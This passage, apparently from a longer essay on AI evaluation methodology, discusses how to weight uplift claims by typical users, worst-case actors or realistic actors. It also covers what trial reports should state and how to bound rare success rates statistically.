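A claim of benefit is best judged first by the typical user's results. If a company says its model helps people fill in tax forms, most of those people should do better with it than without it. Weighting by the average user keeps one impressive demonstration from hiding thousands of failures.

We have to choose whether to average success over people or over tasks. Suppose 90 employees each use a model once a week and succeed half the time, while 10 employees each use it 30 times a week and succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate across employees is 54%, but 81% of tasks succeed. Someone deciding whether the staff need training should look at the average across employees, while someone deciding whether the model is worth its price may care more about the share of tasks that succeed.

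Testing the most capable people who might plausibly try is a better way to rule out danger than averaging across users, because an average can hide rare successes. If skilled, well-funded people can't do the harmful thing even with the model, novices using it probably can't either, so testers don't have to estimate how many people would try. This worst-case testing is also prudent for models that people can download.

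For this purpose, testers should check whether the best actor succeeds, not how much the model helps that actor. In the cheating example, the experts gain only 2 points because they could usually do as well without the model. Testers who measured only the experts' uplift might conclude that the model was harmless, although most of the added successes come from novices.

Worst-case weighting is much less useful once the best actor succeeds. It can't show how many people could do the same, or whether the model made any difference. If every new model fails the test, it also can't help anyone choose between them. Jones and colleagues add that searching hard for the most dangerous prompt can turn up behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and can still miss behaviour the search wasn't designed to find.

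The result also depends on who counts as a plausible user. Including a government with unlimited money could make almost any model look dangerous, even though such a government may have little need for a chatbot.

For policy, the most relevant quantity is usually the number of added successes, weighted by how much harm each does. This is what people generally mean by planning for "realistic actors". It accounts for how many people would try and what they could do without the model. Righetti estimates that his hypothetical AI would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion. A government could compare a figure like that with the cost of restricting the model, including the cost to legitimate biologists.

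Weighting an ability claim by the people who would try can also show where safeguards would do the most good. If most of the added successes come from novices using an ordinary chat product, filters in that product may prevent many of them. If they come from experts, who are better at getting around filters, it may make more sense to watch for suspicious purchases or projects.

The main objection to realistic-actor weighting is that it depends on numbers nobody knows. The two counts of capable Americans show how far experts can disagree, and a company that wants to release a model could choose the lower count. The total may then look precise but rest on a guess. Supporters can reply that people who refuse to estimate these numbers still have to decide whether to release the model, and end up relying on the same guesses without writing them down. That is a good reply as long as the estimates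 include ranges and outsiders can change them. Righetti's model is online, and readers can enter their own figures.

A developer can use these approaches in sequence, starting with the best plausible actor. If that actor fails despite serious effort, the developer has some reason to stop. If the actor succeeds, the developer needs to estimate how many others could, how many of them could already do it without the model, and what would happen if a successful method spread.

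### What a report should state

Readers can choose their own weights only if testers report enough about the people they tested. The table shows the main items to report, using the example of an invented trial in which volunteer treasurers look for a mistake in a charity's accounts.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and standard of success | Find and correct one planted error, as judged by an accountant |
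| Group | 400 volunteer treasurers in small charities |
| Knowledge of the subject | At least a year as treasurer, no accounting qualification |
| Skill with models | Score on a practical test before the trial |
| Model and tools | Named version, with file uploads and a calculator |
| Effort | Up to one hour, with no bonus for a correct answer |
| Attempts | Unlimited conversations, one final answer, no feedback |
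| Comparison | Half of the group, chosen at random, had only the internet |

The entry on attempts should also say who chose the final answer. If the treasurers submitted ten answers and an accountant picked the best one, the result would partly measure the accountant's skill.

The testers should then report how success changes with skill, rather than a single success rate. Suppose they repeated the trial with another model and got the following percentages.

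| Skill with models | Internet only | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 28 | 42 | 30 |
| Second fifth | 29 | 44 | 36 |
| Middle fifth | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Fourth fifth | 31 | 46 | 52 |
| Highest fifth | 32 | 48 | 63 |
| Average | 30 | 45 | 45 |

Both models have an average uplift of 15 points. But model E helps everyone by about the same amount, while model F does almost nothing for the least skilled fifth and doubles the success rate of the most skilled. A charity whose treasurers are split evenly between the two least skilled groups could expect 43% of them to succeed with E and 33% with F. It can calculate this from the testers' success rates and its knowledge of its own treasurers, without running a trial.

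Testers need to measure skill before the trial rather than infer it from the conversations afterwards. They also need enough people at each skill level. Even with 400 treasurers, each fifth of the group using the model would contain only 40 people, giving a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on a result near 50%.

Rare successes are much harder to measure. By the rule of three, about 3,000 novices would have to try and fail before testers could be confident that fewer than one in a thousand would succeed. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included 77 people who had access to models. If 77 novices all failed at a task, their true success rate could still be nearly 4%, or almost 40 successes among 1,000 similar people. When no novice succeeds at a dangerous task, a report should therefore give the highest success rate consistent with the results, rather than zero.
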